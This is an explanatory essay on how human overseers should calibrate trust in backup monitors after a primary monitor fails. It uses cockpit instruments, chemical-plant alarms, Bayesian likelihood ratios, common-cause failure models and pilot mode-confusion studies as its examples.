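# How people judge backup monitors after a primary monitor fails

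## What is a backup monitor, and what does it mean to trust it well?

People who supervise aircraft, chemical plants or AI systems mostly infer what the system is doing from instruments, alarms and displays. The primary monitor is the tool they normally use for this. A backup monitor is any other source of information about the same state that remains available when the primary fails. Designers install some backups as spares, while others are on the panel for a different reason and become backups only when someone needs them. Most research on how people treat backups belongs to human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, and much of it comes from aviation.

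A pilot flying inside cloud cannot see the horizon or tell by feel whether the wings are level. The attitude indicator replaces the horizon with a single picture that shows whether the nose points up or down (pitch) and whether the aircraft leans to one side (bank). *Attitude Indicator* (2003), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for owners of small aeroplanes, says that most pilots rely heavily on the instrument in cloud because it is easy to read and sits in the middle of their view. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, in *Instrument flying*, calls it the master instrument and ranks its failure as the most serious.

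If the attitude indicator fails, the engine and controls still work, but the pilot has lost the instrument that shows which way up the aircraft is. The pilot has to keep control using the instruments that still work, which are the altimeter, airspeed indicator, turn indicator and compass. Pilots call this flying on partial panel.

### Four kinds of backup

The easiest backup to use is an identical spare, which shows the same quantity in the same form. The U.S. Navy's *Instrument Flight*, a training text, tells a pilot whose attitude display has failed to use the standby attitude indicator and the view outside, if there is one. The FAA's 2003 guidance lets owners of many small aeroplanes replace the turn indicator with a second attitude indicator, partly because the pilot can then go on reading pitch and bank as before. The second instrument must have its own power source. In most small aeroplanes,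 one vacuum pump spins the gyroscopes of both the attitude indicator and the heading indicator, so if the pump failed, a spare that ran on it would stop too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables or corrupts both the primary and the backup.

Using a different sensor to measure the same quantity avoids some of that risk. The heading indicator uses a gyroscope and the compass uses a magnet, but both show which way the aircraft points. The FAA's *Gyroscopic Instruments* (1977) tells pilots to set the heading indicator to match the compass before take-off. The compass needs no pump, so a pump failure doesn't affect it, but it swings in turns and takes more skill to read.

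Other signs are indirect, and the overseer has to infer the state from them. *In-Flight Emergencies*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, lists several that help to confirm or rule out a climb or descent: the altimeter, the airspeed and vertical speed indicators, engine and wind noise, and the change of pressure in the ears. None of them measures pitch. A pilot who sees height falling and speed rising concludes that the nose is down. This is usually right, but an aircraft in sinking air can lose height with its nose level.

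The turn indicator falls between a different sensor and an indirect sign. The 1977 circular describes the vacuum gyros and the electric turn indicator as a "primary and backup method" of control. But the turn indicator shows only that the aircraft is turning and whether it is turning at the standard three degrees per second. It doesn't give the bank angle or any information about pitch.

The last kind of backup is another person. AVweb's *Partial Panel Prognosis* advises pilots who have lost instruments to tell air traffic control, for instance with the phrase "no-gyro". A controller can then watch the aircraft on radar and tell the pilot when to start and stop each turn. People bring judgement, but they also rely on instruments, so their value as a backup depends partly on which instruments they use. The controller's radar does not depend on the aircraft's vacuum pump. A co-pilot who reads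 the same failed dial as the pilot can check the pilot's reading but has no independent measurement.

### Trust and dependence

Most work on trust in machines starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) still uses this definition unchanged. The part about vulnerability matters for backups. A pilot risks nothing by believing the standby horizon while parked, but a pilot who relies on it in cloud after the main horizon has failed is in danger if it is wrong.

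Trust in this sense is an attitude, which Lee and See distinguish from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. Beliefs about a tool shape the attitude, which in turn shapes an intention to use the tool, and the person acts on that intention unless something prevents it. The beliefs can concern the tool's performance (how well it has worked so far), its process (whether its way of working suits the situation) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Lee and See suggest that trust based on several of these is sturdier than trust based on one.

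By that account, a backup starts at a disadvantage. An overseer has watched the primary perform for hundreds of hours but may never have needed the backup, and so has seen little of how it performs. Trust in the backup has to rest on knowing how it works, or only on the fact that somebody installed it for this situation.

Dependence is what the overseer does with a tool's output. Lee and See call this behaviour "reliance", but researchers who study alarms give that word a narrower meaning. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, use "dependence" for the general behaviour, which leaves "reliance" for the narrower meaning.

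### Alarms and silence

An attitude indicator always shows a reading, but an alarm is mostly silent, and its silence is also informative. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) uses the example of a simplified cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. When the warning comes on, the pilot can act on it or not. When it stays off, the pilot can take that to mean there is no ice, or can keep checking anyway. Meyer calls the response to the alarm compliance and the response to its silence reliance. He had raised the distinction more tentatively in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), as two possible dimensions of trust in a warning system.

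Separating the two responses is useful because alarms can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a miss is silence when something is wrong. A hit is a correct alarm. Wickens and Colcombe give the counts for two versions of a simulated alarm that warns a pilot when another aircraft will pass too close. Each version monitored 80 passing aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course.

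| Alarm setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 36 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Lower threshold | 42 | 4 | 16 | 18 |

Both versions were right about 60 of the 80 aircraft, so both are 75% reliable by Lopez and colleagues' definition, the percentage of events a tool handles correctly. A pilot should still treat them differently. With the higher threshold, 36 of 46 alarms were real (78%), compared with 42 of 58 (72%) with the lower. Silence was correct 24 of 34 times (71%) with the higher threshold and 18 of 22 times (82%) with the lower. A pilot should therefore comply somewhat more readily with alarms from the higher-threshold version and rely more on silence from the lower-threshold one.

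Wickens and Colcombe write that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. These counts make both alarms look better than they would if conflicts were rarer, since more than half of the passing aircraft were real conflicts. Where trouble is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber hits, and Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false. The likelihood ratio does not change with the frequency of trouble. It is the probability of an alarm when there is trouble divided by the probability of an alarm when there is none (about 2.7 for the higher threshold here).

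### Calibration

Trusting a backup monitor well means matching your trust to its real capability, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust that exceeds the monitor's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. For example, if a standby horizon gives a correct picture in nine out of ten failures of a certain kind, a pilot who expects it to be right about that often in those failures is well calibrated.

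The words "of that sort" matter because a standby that has agreed with the main horizon on every flight for ten years may be useless today if the fault that stopped the main one also cut the standby's power. Lee and See distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust that apply here. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component rather than to the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability rather than just the long-run average. A pilot who has just lost the main horizon needs both, because they have to judge the standby separately from the rest of the panel and by its current condition.

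Badly calibrated trust tends to lead to two errors in behavior, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. The field still uses these terms. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. A single instrument failure can produce both errors at once. A pilot who keeps following a failing attitude indicator is misusing it, and is probably disusing a working turn indicator.

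*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. This assumes that people act on their trust, but they may not. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a tool and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. In turbulence, with a radio call coming in, a pilot can have full confidence in a standby horizon low on the panel and still steer by the main one out of habit.

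The opposite case, dependence without trust, matters more for backups. A pilot who doubts the only remaining source of bank information will probably follow it anyway, because the alternative is to guess. The pilot then depends on the instrument completely while trusting it little, and has made no mistake. Anyone who recorded only the control movements would conclude that the pilot trusted the instrument. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of trust when the backup is the only source left, so researchers who want to measure trust have to ask people about it, usually with a rating scale.

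### Three tasks, and three ways for a primary to fail

After a primary monitor fails, its overseer has to notice the failure, work out what it affects, and decide how much to trust the remaining monitors. The FAA's 2003 guidance lists the points at which pilots lose control of the aircraft after an instrument failure, in nearly the same order. Some pilots never recognise the failure and keep following wrong indications. Some lose control while still working out which system has failed. Others lose it later, while flying on partial panel (using only the instruments that still work), which can be confusing while the failed instrument is still in view. The FAA recommends carrying something to cover it.

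The middle task is easy to underrate. A pilot who decides that the attitude indicator has broken and turns to the heading indicator may be switching to another failing gyroscope driven by the same pump. AOPA's *Spatial Disorientation Accidents* describes a pilot in this position as having to determine which of the disagreeing instruments are right. The pilot cannot determine this from two disagreeing instruments alone and needs further evidence, such as the gauge that shows whether the pump is still producing suction.

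Deciding which instruments to believe is also a separate skill from flying on them. According to an FAA safety text, many pilots may be proficient on partial panel but have no training in deciding to switch to it.

How hard each task is depends on how the primary fails. The easiest failure to handle is one where the primary goes blank. A dark screen or a red warning flag is hard to overlook, so the pilot can go straight to working out what the failure affects and what still works.

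A primary that gives wrong readings is much worse. The FAA's 2003 guidance calls the failure of a vacuum gyroscope insidious, because the gyroscope runs down slowly and its readings still look plausible as they become wrong. AOPA describes a student practicing in cloud on a training flight when the vacuum pump stopped. The student followed the failing attitude and heading indicators into a slow spiral. In such a failure, the pilot needs the backup first as evidence that something is wrong and then as the replacement, and has to believe it over a primary that still appears to work. A warning flag helps only with the faults it can detect. The FAA accepts a second attitude indicator whose flag monitors the power supply, but it recommends one that also monitors the gyroscope's speed, since a gyroscope can slow down while its power supply is working.

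The third way to fail is specific to alarms, which can stop warning without any change on the panel. If the traffic alarm in the table had been dead throughout, it would have produced 46 misses and 34 correct silences, and each silence would have looked the same as a working alarm's. The pilot's carburettor warning light is off both when there is no ice and when the sensor has failed. A pilot who relies on that light, in Meyer's sense, has no reason to begin any of the three tasks. Something other than the light has to reveal the fault, such as a test button, a second sensor, or an engine that starts to run rough.

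## How much should a backup be believed after the primary fails?

An operator at a chemical plant watches the pressure in a sealed vessel. The primary monitor is a gauge, and the backup is a separate alarm that sounds when the pressure is too high. With the alarm silent, the operator notices that the gauge did not move while a pump started and stopped, and concludes that the gauge has failed.

Suppose the pressure is too high on 5% of the operator's checks. The alarm sounds on 90% of those checks and on 10% of the checks when the pressure is normal. (These figures, like the others for this vessel, are invented.) In 1,000 checks, the pressure will be too high about 50 times, and the alarm will sound on 45 of those checks. It will also sound on 95 of the 950 checks when the pressure is normal. So 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are real. The alarm stays silent on the other 860 checks, and the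 pressure is too high on 5 of those, or 0.6%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers with less counting. It uses odds, the chance of trouble divided by the chance of no trouble, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the odds of high pressure become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The likelihood ratio of silence is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, so the odds become 1 to 171, a probability of 0.6%. Most alarms are false because high pressure is rare, but an alarm still makes high pressure more than six times as likely as it was before.

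The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. *Moving beyond sensitivity and specificity*, a guide for doctors, calculates a likelihood ratio of 5.9 for a positive exercise test for heart disease. If a doctor had put the chance of disease at 50% before the test, or odds of 1 to 1, a positive result would raise the odds to 5.9 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

A backup's alarm and its silence each have their own likelihood ratio, as Deeks and Altman (2004) point out for medical test results in *Diagnostic tests 4*. The primary's failure can change one ratio without changing the other.

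### When the same fault may have disabled the backup

The gauge and the alarm both sense the pressure through the same thin pipe. If something blocks the pipe, both keep registering the last normal pressure. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a blockage stopped the gauge. In that case, the alarm will stay silent however the pressure in the vessel changes.

When the pressure is too high, the alarm now stays silent 37% of the time: 30% because of the blockage, and 7% because a working alarm misses a tenth of the remaining 70%. When the pressure is normal, it stays silent 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio of silence therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.40, and the chance of trouble when the alarm is silent more than triples, from 0.6% to 2.1%. That is still less than the 5% the operator started with. Even if the operator knew that the alarm was stuck on "normal", its silence would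 leave the chance at 5%.

If the alarm sounds, the chance that the pressure is too high is still 32%. The possible blockage lowers the chance of an alarm from 90% to 63% when the pressure is too high, and from 10% to 7% when it is normal, so an alarm is still nine times as likely when the pressure is too high. An alarm stuck on "normal" cannot sound, so one that sounds isn't stuck. The operator should rely less on silence but comply with an alarm exactly as before.

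After the primary fails, the backup can be expected to catch 63% of trouble instead of 90%, so an operator is right to rate it as less trustworthy overall. But an operator who also becomes slower to act on its alarms is making a mistake. Trust ratings are hard to interpret because a single rating can't distinguish between these two reactions.

The fault that stops the primary can also leave the backup stuck on "alarm". Engineers often build alarms to sound when they lose power, so that nobody mistakes a power failure for normal conditions. Suppose that an electrical fault stopped the gauge, and that there is a 30% chance that it also cut the alarm's power and left it sounding. The alarm now sounds 93% of the time when the pressure is too high and 37% of the time when it is normal. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls to 2.5, and the chance that the pressure is too high when the alarm sounds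 is only 12%. When the alarm is silent, that chance is still 0.6%, because this kind of alarm can be silent only if it has power. The operator should therefore comply less readily with an alarm but rely on silence as before.

The operator therefore needs to know both that the fault may have reached the backup and whether it would make the backup sound false alarms or stay silent. If they have no idea and split the 30% evenly between the two, the probability of a real problem is about 16% after an alarm and about 1.5% after silence, so both deserve somewhat less weight.

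### When the primary's failure is a sign of trouble

Very high pressure can damage a gauge. If a gauge is 4.75 times as likely to fail when the pressure is too high, then its failure is evidence of high pressure, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75. The failure raises the odds that the pressure is too high from 1:19 to 1:4, or from a 5% chance to a 20% chance, before the operator considers the alarm.

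| Chance of trouble before the backup's signal | State of the backup | Chance after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Working | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 30% chance of being stuck on "normal" | 32% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 30% chance of being stuck on "alarm" | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20% | Working | 69% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 30% chance of being stuck on "normal" | 69% | 9% |

In the last row, silence leaves a 9% chance of trouble, higher than the 5% that applied before the gauge failed, so the operator should be more worried than on an ordinary day even though the alarm is quiet. The rise from 2.1% to 9% comes entirely from the increased risk in the vessel, though the operator might describe it as losing faith in the alarm. An alarm now means a 69% chance of trouble, so the operator has reason to comply with the backup more readily than before the gauge failed.

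The last row assumes that a blockage is equally likely at high and normal pressure. If high pressure also makes a blockage more likely, an alarm and silence are both weaker evidence than the table shows.

### How engineers estimate shared failures

The operator guessed the 30%. Reliability engineers estimate such figures from records of past failures, and their simplest method is the beta-factor model. It starts with the probability Q that a unit fails when someone needs it. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable every unit in the group at once, and the rest strike one unit at a time. The probability that both units in a pair fail is then:

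((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose Q is 1% and β is 10%. If the two units failed independently, both would fail about once in 10,000 demands. When shared causes are included, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 joint failures come from shared causes.

An overseer whose primary has just failed needs a different figure, the chance that the backup has failed too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates this when it judges how serious a fault at a power plant was. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) uses the alpha-factor model, which also covers groups of more than two units by counting what fraction of past failures involved one unit, two units and so on. For a pair, the model can take the same form as the beta-factor model, and the chance that the backup fails if the primary has failed is then (1 − β)Q + β. With the figures above, that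 is about 11%, compared with 1% before anyone knew the primary had failed.

The NRC writes that analysts who leave the shared-failure probability at its ordinary value will always underestimate the risk. The updated value averages over failures with many different causes, so it may also be too high or too low for the one at hand. If two gyroscopes run on one vacuum pump and the pump stops, the second gyroscope will almost certainly fail, but if a bearing wears out in the first, the second may be no more likely to fail than usual. A newer version, the causal alpha factor method, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has reviewed, includes the cause of the failure in the estimate. A pilot who checks the suction gauge before trusting the second gyroscope is doing something similar.

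Regulators and plant owners disagree about how broadly to define a cause. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency diesel generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. The NRC defines the cause as the staff's failure to check that equipment works after maintenance, which could have disabled the other generator in some different way. One could argue instead that the fault was confined to the first generator, because nobody had recently painted the other. In another example, a generator leaked oil because a plastic shipping plug had been left where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had metal caps, but the NRC still treated the cause as one they could share, because the same faulty purchasing checks applied to all five.

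The broad definition is useful for monitors because it covers more than pipes and power supplies. Two instruments with different sensors may still depend on the same technician or the same faulty calibration procedure. But applied too loosely, the definition would make any failure a reason to doubt every other tool in the building. An overseer needs an estimate of how often the shared practice disables a second unit. The NRC expects that to be rare for most typical components, even after a first failure.

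For that reason, the NRC expects the second unit to pass if someone tests it after the first has failed, and its analysts do not lower their risk estimate when it does. This suits the NRC's purpose, which is to measure how much risk a bad practice created at the plant. If analysts counted successes, they would have to assign zero risk to every event that did not damage the reactor core.

An operator who wants to know whether an alarm works now should test it. If raising the pressure in the shared pipe sets off the alarm, the pipe is clear and silence is again evidence that the pressure is normal. A button that tests only the horn would show much less, since the horn can work while the pipe is blocked. The NRC's caution about timing still applies, because a shared cause may disable the two units at different times. A backup that passes a test now may therefore fail before the operator has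 finished using it.

The NRC's examples are generators and valves, which mostly either work or don't. A monitor can also keep running but give the wrong answer. An operator can use the beta factor to estimate the chance that a shared fault has also affected the backup, but still has to work out whether that fault would keep the backup silent or make it raise a false alarm.

### Why agreement between two backups may add little

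Suppose the vessel has two backup alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, and both go off. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 81, and the chance of trouble rises from 5% to 81%. If the second alarm always copies the first, it adds no information, and the chance is 32%, the same as with one alarm.

Most real pairs of alarms fall somewhere between full independence and full copying. If the second alarm gives the same answer as the first on half of all occasions, right or wrong, because of something they share, and is independent on the rest, then two alarms mean a 45% chance of trouble. Even if the second alarm copies the first on only a tenth of occasions, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 81 to about 43. This is because two independent alarms would both go off only 1% of the time when nothing is wrong, and even occasional copying nearly doubles that rate. The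 same would be true of two language models that tend to make the same mistakes.

If one alarm sounds and the other stays silent, their likelihood ratios cancel and the operator's estimate returns to 5%. A pilot with two disagreeing instruments and no third source is in the same position.

### What a short record proves

Backups usually have short records because people seldom need them. Suppose staff have raised the pressure on purpose ten times, and the alarm sounded every time. Under a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the true rate is below x after n successes in n tests is xⁿ⁺¹. For ten tests, 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05, so there is still about a 5% chance that the alarm detects less than 76% of trouble.

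Confidence in the backup grows slowly with more tests. Staff would need 58 successes in a row to reduce to 5% the chance that its detection rate is below 95%, and 298 in a row to do the same for a rate of 99%. The ten tests also don't show how often the backup gives false alarms, because the pressure was high in all of them.

The best single estimate after ten successes is 11/12, or 92%, and the operator can use that figure for a single decision. The uncertainty around the estimate matters when new evidence arrives. If the alarm misses on the eleventh test, the estimate drops from 92% to 85%. After 1,000 successes, one miss would lower it only from 99.9% to 99.8%. So a person who loses a lot of trust in a little-used backup after one error is not necessarily overreacting.

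A uniform prior is a poor starting point if similar equipment has a long record elsewhere. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* estimates how often components at US commercial nuclear plants fail on demand. It gives these estimates as beta distributions, the same family as the ten-test estimate. An operator who started from a pooled estimate like that would have more evidence than ten tests provide.

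However, pooling doesn't solve the problem of conditions. Tests made while the pipe was clear don't show how often the things that break the gauge also break the alarm. Only cases in which a gauge failed can show that. Years of agreement with the primary can mislead in the same way. If the primary had been an alarm as good as the backup, a backup stuck on "normal" throughout would still have agreed with it 86% of the time, because both would have been silent.

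### When to act

The right action also depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when there is trouble, and let N be how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when there isn't. If the chance of trouble is p, doing nothing risks an average loss of pM, and acting risks an average loss of (1 − p)N. The operator should act when the first is larger, which works out as:

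p > N / (N + M)

If missing high pressure is 15 times as bad as shutting down needlessly, the operator should shut the plant down whenever the chance of high pressure is above 1/16, or about 6%. Every alarm in the table meets that threshold. Even the weakest implies a 12% chance, so an operator who has good reason to doubt it should still shut down. The operator can keep the plant running when silence leaves a 0.6%, 2.1% or 2.7% chance of high pressure, but should shut it down when silence leaves a 9% chance.

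If missing trouble is only four times as bad as shutting down needlessly, the threshold for a shutdown is a 20% chance of trouble. The alarm that implies a 12% chance is then too weak to justify one, and the chance of trouble when the backup is silent is always far below the threshold. The operator is right to trust the backup less in both cases, but this changes what the operator should do in only one of them.

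The operator may also be able to test the pipe before deciding. In the case where the alarm's silence leaves a 9% chance of trouble, above the 6% threshold for shutting down, the pipe has a 37% chance of being blocked. If the test finds the pipe clear, the chance of trouble falls to 2.7% and the plant can keep running. If it finds a blockage, the chance of trouble rises to 20% and the operator should shut down. Shutting down at once has an average loss equal to 0.91 needless shutdowns, and testing first reduces that to 0.55. The test is worth doing if the loss from running it is less than about a third of the loss from a needless shutdown.

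Checking a backup leaves less time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a related trade-off in collision warnings for cars. Earlier warnings give drivers more time, which makes them more likely to avoid the hazard, but these warnings are more often unnecessary.

### When lower trust is rational

Whether trust in the backup should fall depends on why the primary stopped. If a technician has switched the gauge off for planned maintenance, that is no evidence that the alarm is faulty. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) likewise treats a unit that is out for testing or maintenance separately from one that has failed. If the gauge failed for an unknown reason, it is rational to trust the alarm less, in proportion to the chance that the same cause affected both. If the operator then finds a cause that could not have affected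 the alarm, such as a broken needle on the gauge, trust should return to its earlier level.

The same test applies to a whole panel of instruments. Trusting them as one unit, called system-wide trust, makes sense only to the extent that they can fail together.

Lower trust in the backup is not a reason to pay it less attention. While the gauge worked, the alarm added little, because the operator could read the pressure directly. After the gauge fails, if the estimated chance of trouble is 20%, even a doubtful alarm can raise that estimate to 69% if it sounds or lower it to 9% if it stays silent. The operator may have no other information that would change the estimate.

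## Do operators notice that the primary has failed?

The operator of the pressure vessel began to doubt the gauge after noticing that it hadn't moved while a pump started and stopped. An operator who missed that would have kept relying on the gauge and had no reason to rethink what the alarm's silence meant.

Much of the research on whether operators notice problems comes from airliners in which automation flies most of the route. In most of these studies, the instruments work properly but the pilot is wrong about what the automation is doing. This differs somewhat from a primary monitor failing, but the pilot is in a similar position because their understanding of the aircraft is out of date and other instruments could reveal the error.

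Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for when automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Mode confusion, the belief that a system is in one operating mode when it is in another, is a common cause. The confusion can last for some time before it leads to a surprise, and it may end without one.

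### How a mode changes without a command

A mode is one of the ways the automation can fly the aircraft, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) count at least five methods a pilot can use just to change altitude. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, they argue that this flexibility requires the pilot to know more about the system and keep track of which mode is active.

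Early autopilots changed mode only when the pilot told them to. Later ones can change in three ways, according to *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. The pilot can press a button that starts a mode at once, or arm a mode in advance to start when the aircraft meets some condition, such as reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The automation can also change mode without any instruction, usually to keep the aircraft within its safe limits.

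An unexpected wind can cause a change of this last kind. The flight computer plans a descent path using the forecast wind. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft has to speed up to stay on the path, and the automation allows this only up to a limit. If the aircraft would have to exceed that limit to stay within 150 feet of the path, the automation stops following the path and controls speed instead, without any input from the pilots.

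A pilot can also trigger a mode by accident while doing something else. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had set earlier, so the automation had switched to the mode that levels off there. The pilot then set a lower altitude, which in that mode switched the automation to another mode called OPEN DESCENT. At any other time, setting a lower altitude would not have started a descent by itself.

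In OPEN DESCENT, the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. It also ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending very fast. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, so had no reason to expect a change of mode.

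### Why pilots miss the change

The aircraft displays the change in a strip at the top of the main flight display, which shows the current modes as short letter codes, such as V/S for vertical speed. But pilots seldom look at the strip. Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001), cited in the Brazilian paper, found that it usually got less than 5% of pilots' viewing time.

This habit is less careless than it sounds, because an airliner's behaviour changes slowly for most of a flight and pilots can wait to check the codes until they expect a change. After pressing a button, they also see the nose move and the thrust change, which normally confirms that the new mode has started. The habit works for changes that pilots expect, but nothing prompts them to check the codes when a change is unexpected.

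The display can also be easy to misread. On the original Airbus A320, pilots set the descent angle and the descent rate with the same knob and read both in the same window. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) explains that "-32" could mean either a descent of 3.2 degrees or one of 3,200 feet per minute. A small label beside the number showed which mode was active. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.2-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot in the wrong mode would descend four times as fast as intended. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a descent rate.

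As a result, crews mostly discover a wrong mode from what the aircraft does. Woods and Sarter give the examples of an aircraft flying past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off. Here the strip of codes is the primary monitor of the automation, and the altimeter and vertical speed indicator are its backups. The backups don't depend on the pilot's mistaken belief, but they can reveal a wrong mode only after the aircraft has started to go the wrong way, which may leave too little time to recover.

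### How often automation surprises pilots

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft in a state the crew did not want.

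In June 2021, 145 pilots in the Brazilian survey reported an average of 2.01 cases of mode confusion in their last year of operations. A third of the pilots reported none. The average is approximate, because pilots answered in ranges and one who reported more than 20 cases had also said they rarely experienced mode confusion. The pandemic had probably reduced the amount of flying that year. Most pilots chose the approach, the descent or the go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, as the phases of flight most prone to confusion. Crews are busy and close to the ground in these phases.

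The two rates are similar but measure different things, because automation can surprise a pilot who knows which mode it is in. Both surveys also depend on respondents' memory and on who chose to answer.

More basically, pilots can report only the cases they noticed. If a pilot was wrong about the mode for five minutes and the automation then happened to switch to the mode the pilot had in mind, neither survey would count it. So the surveys show that surprises are common and mostly harmless, but not what share of failures go unnoticed. To measure that, researchers have to create the fault themselves and record when someone reacts.

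### Noticing trouble without finding its cause

Johnson and Pritchett tested 12 airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pilots flew landing approaches in low visibility by choosing a descent angle for the autopilot to follow. They called out their settings, and an experimenter acting as the other pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter entered a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute instead of the angle.

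Of the 12 pilots, one noticed at once and another took control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six acted only at about 500 feet above the ground, after losing about 2,800 feet over almost a minute. The other four hit the ground in the simulation. Johnson and Pritchett judged that only the first two pilots had acted in time.

The displays were correct throughout. The transparent display in front of the pilot showed a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute and a flight path far steeper than usual, and the main display below it showed the code for the wrong mode. All 12 pilots, including the four who never acted, were worried about the descent and the rising speed, but only one worked out that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. Some asked for the speed brakes or for a slightly shallower descent angle. A shallower angle made sense only if the autopilot was following an angle, so the pilots who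 asked for one had seen the evidence that it wasn't and still believed that it was.

The experiment made the error harder to catch than it would be in service. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a transparent display of this kind, and the simulator had no ground proximity alarm. The researchers had also told the pilots that the study was about when they could see the runway, which drew their attention away from the mode codes. Even so, the pilots were experienced and had time to watch the instruments during the descent, and most of them did not find the cause of their worry.

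Sarter and Woods found similar gaps when 20 airline pilots flew a simulated mission with several planned problems. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 13 did not realise that the automation was still controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

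Another problem in the same mission was more like the failure of a primary monitor. On the final approach, the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway at the right angle. About half of the pilots did not know how the automation would behave without the signal, and many had difficulty noticing the loss.

Pilots in a cockpit have little time to think, which might explain some of these results. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe removed most of that time pressure by giving airline pilots written accounts of surprising events and asking what could have caused each one. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 completed usable questionnaires. The table shows how many gave only acceptable explanations and how many gave no acceptable ones. The rest gave a mixture.

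| Event | What explains it | Only acceptable explanations | No acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam that it should turn onto | It was too fast, or its angle to the beam was too large, for it to turn in time | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a lower altitude | The autopilot was already levelling off at the old altitude and did not act on the new one | 49% | 42% |
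| The aircraft does not turn just after take-off | The autopilot can't turn until it reaches a certain height | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft does not follow the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the computer held the last heading | 29% | 58% |
| The aircraft misses altitude limits on the way down | The computer's calculations, which the pilot can't see, did not produce a descent that met them | 21% | 61% |

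The paper's abstract gives the range of correct answers as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the number of pilots who answered correctly, not the percentage. Either way, most pilots could explain the overshoot, because a person flying by hand would have the same trouble. Few could explain the events that depended on how the flight computer stores a route or calculates a descent. More flying experience made no measurable difference.

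These pilots already knew that something had gone wrong, so a pilot in flight would probably do worse. The cause matters for judging the backup because, as with the pressure gauge, it determines which other instruments are suspect. When an aircraft misses an altitude limit, the pilot has reason to doubt the altimeter if the cause is a faulty altitude sensor, but not if it is a tailwind.

### Failing to look, or misreading what one sees

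Researchers have two main explanations for why people miss these problems. One is complacency. In a model that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010, people who work with reliable automation come to trust it too much and check it less. This tendency grows as long as nothing goes wrong, because they have no reason to change. On this account, people miss the problem because they aren't looking at the backup, even though it shows the correct information.

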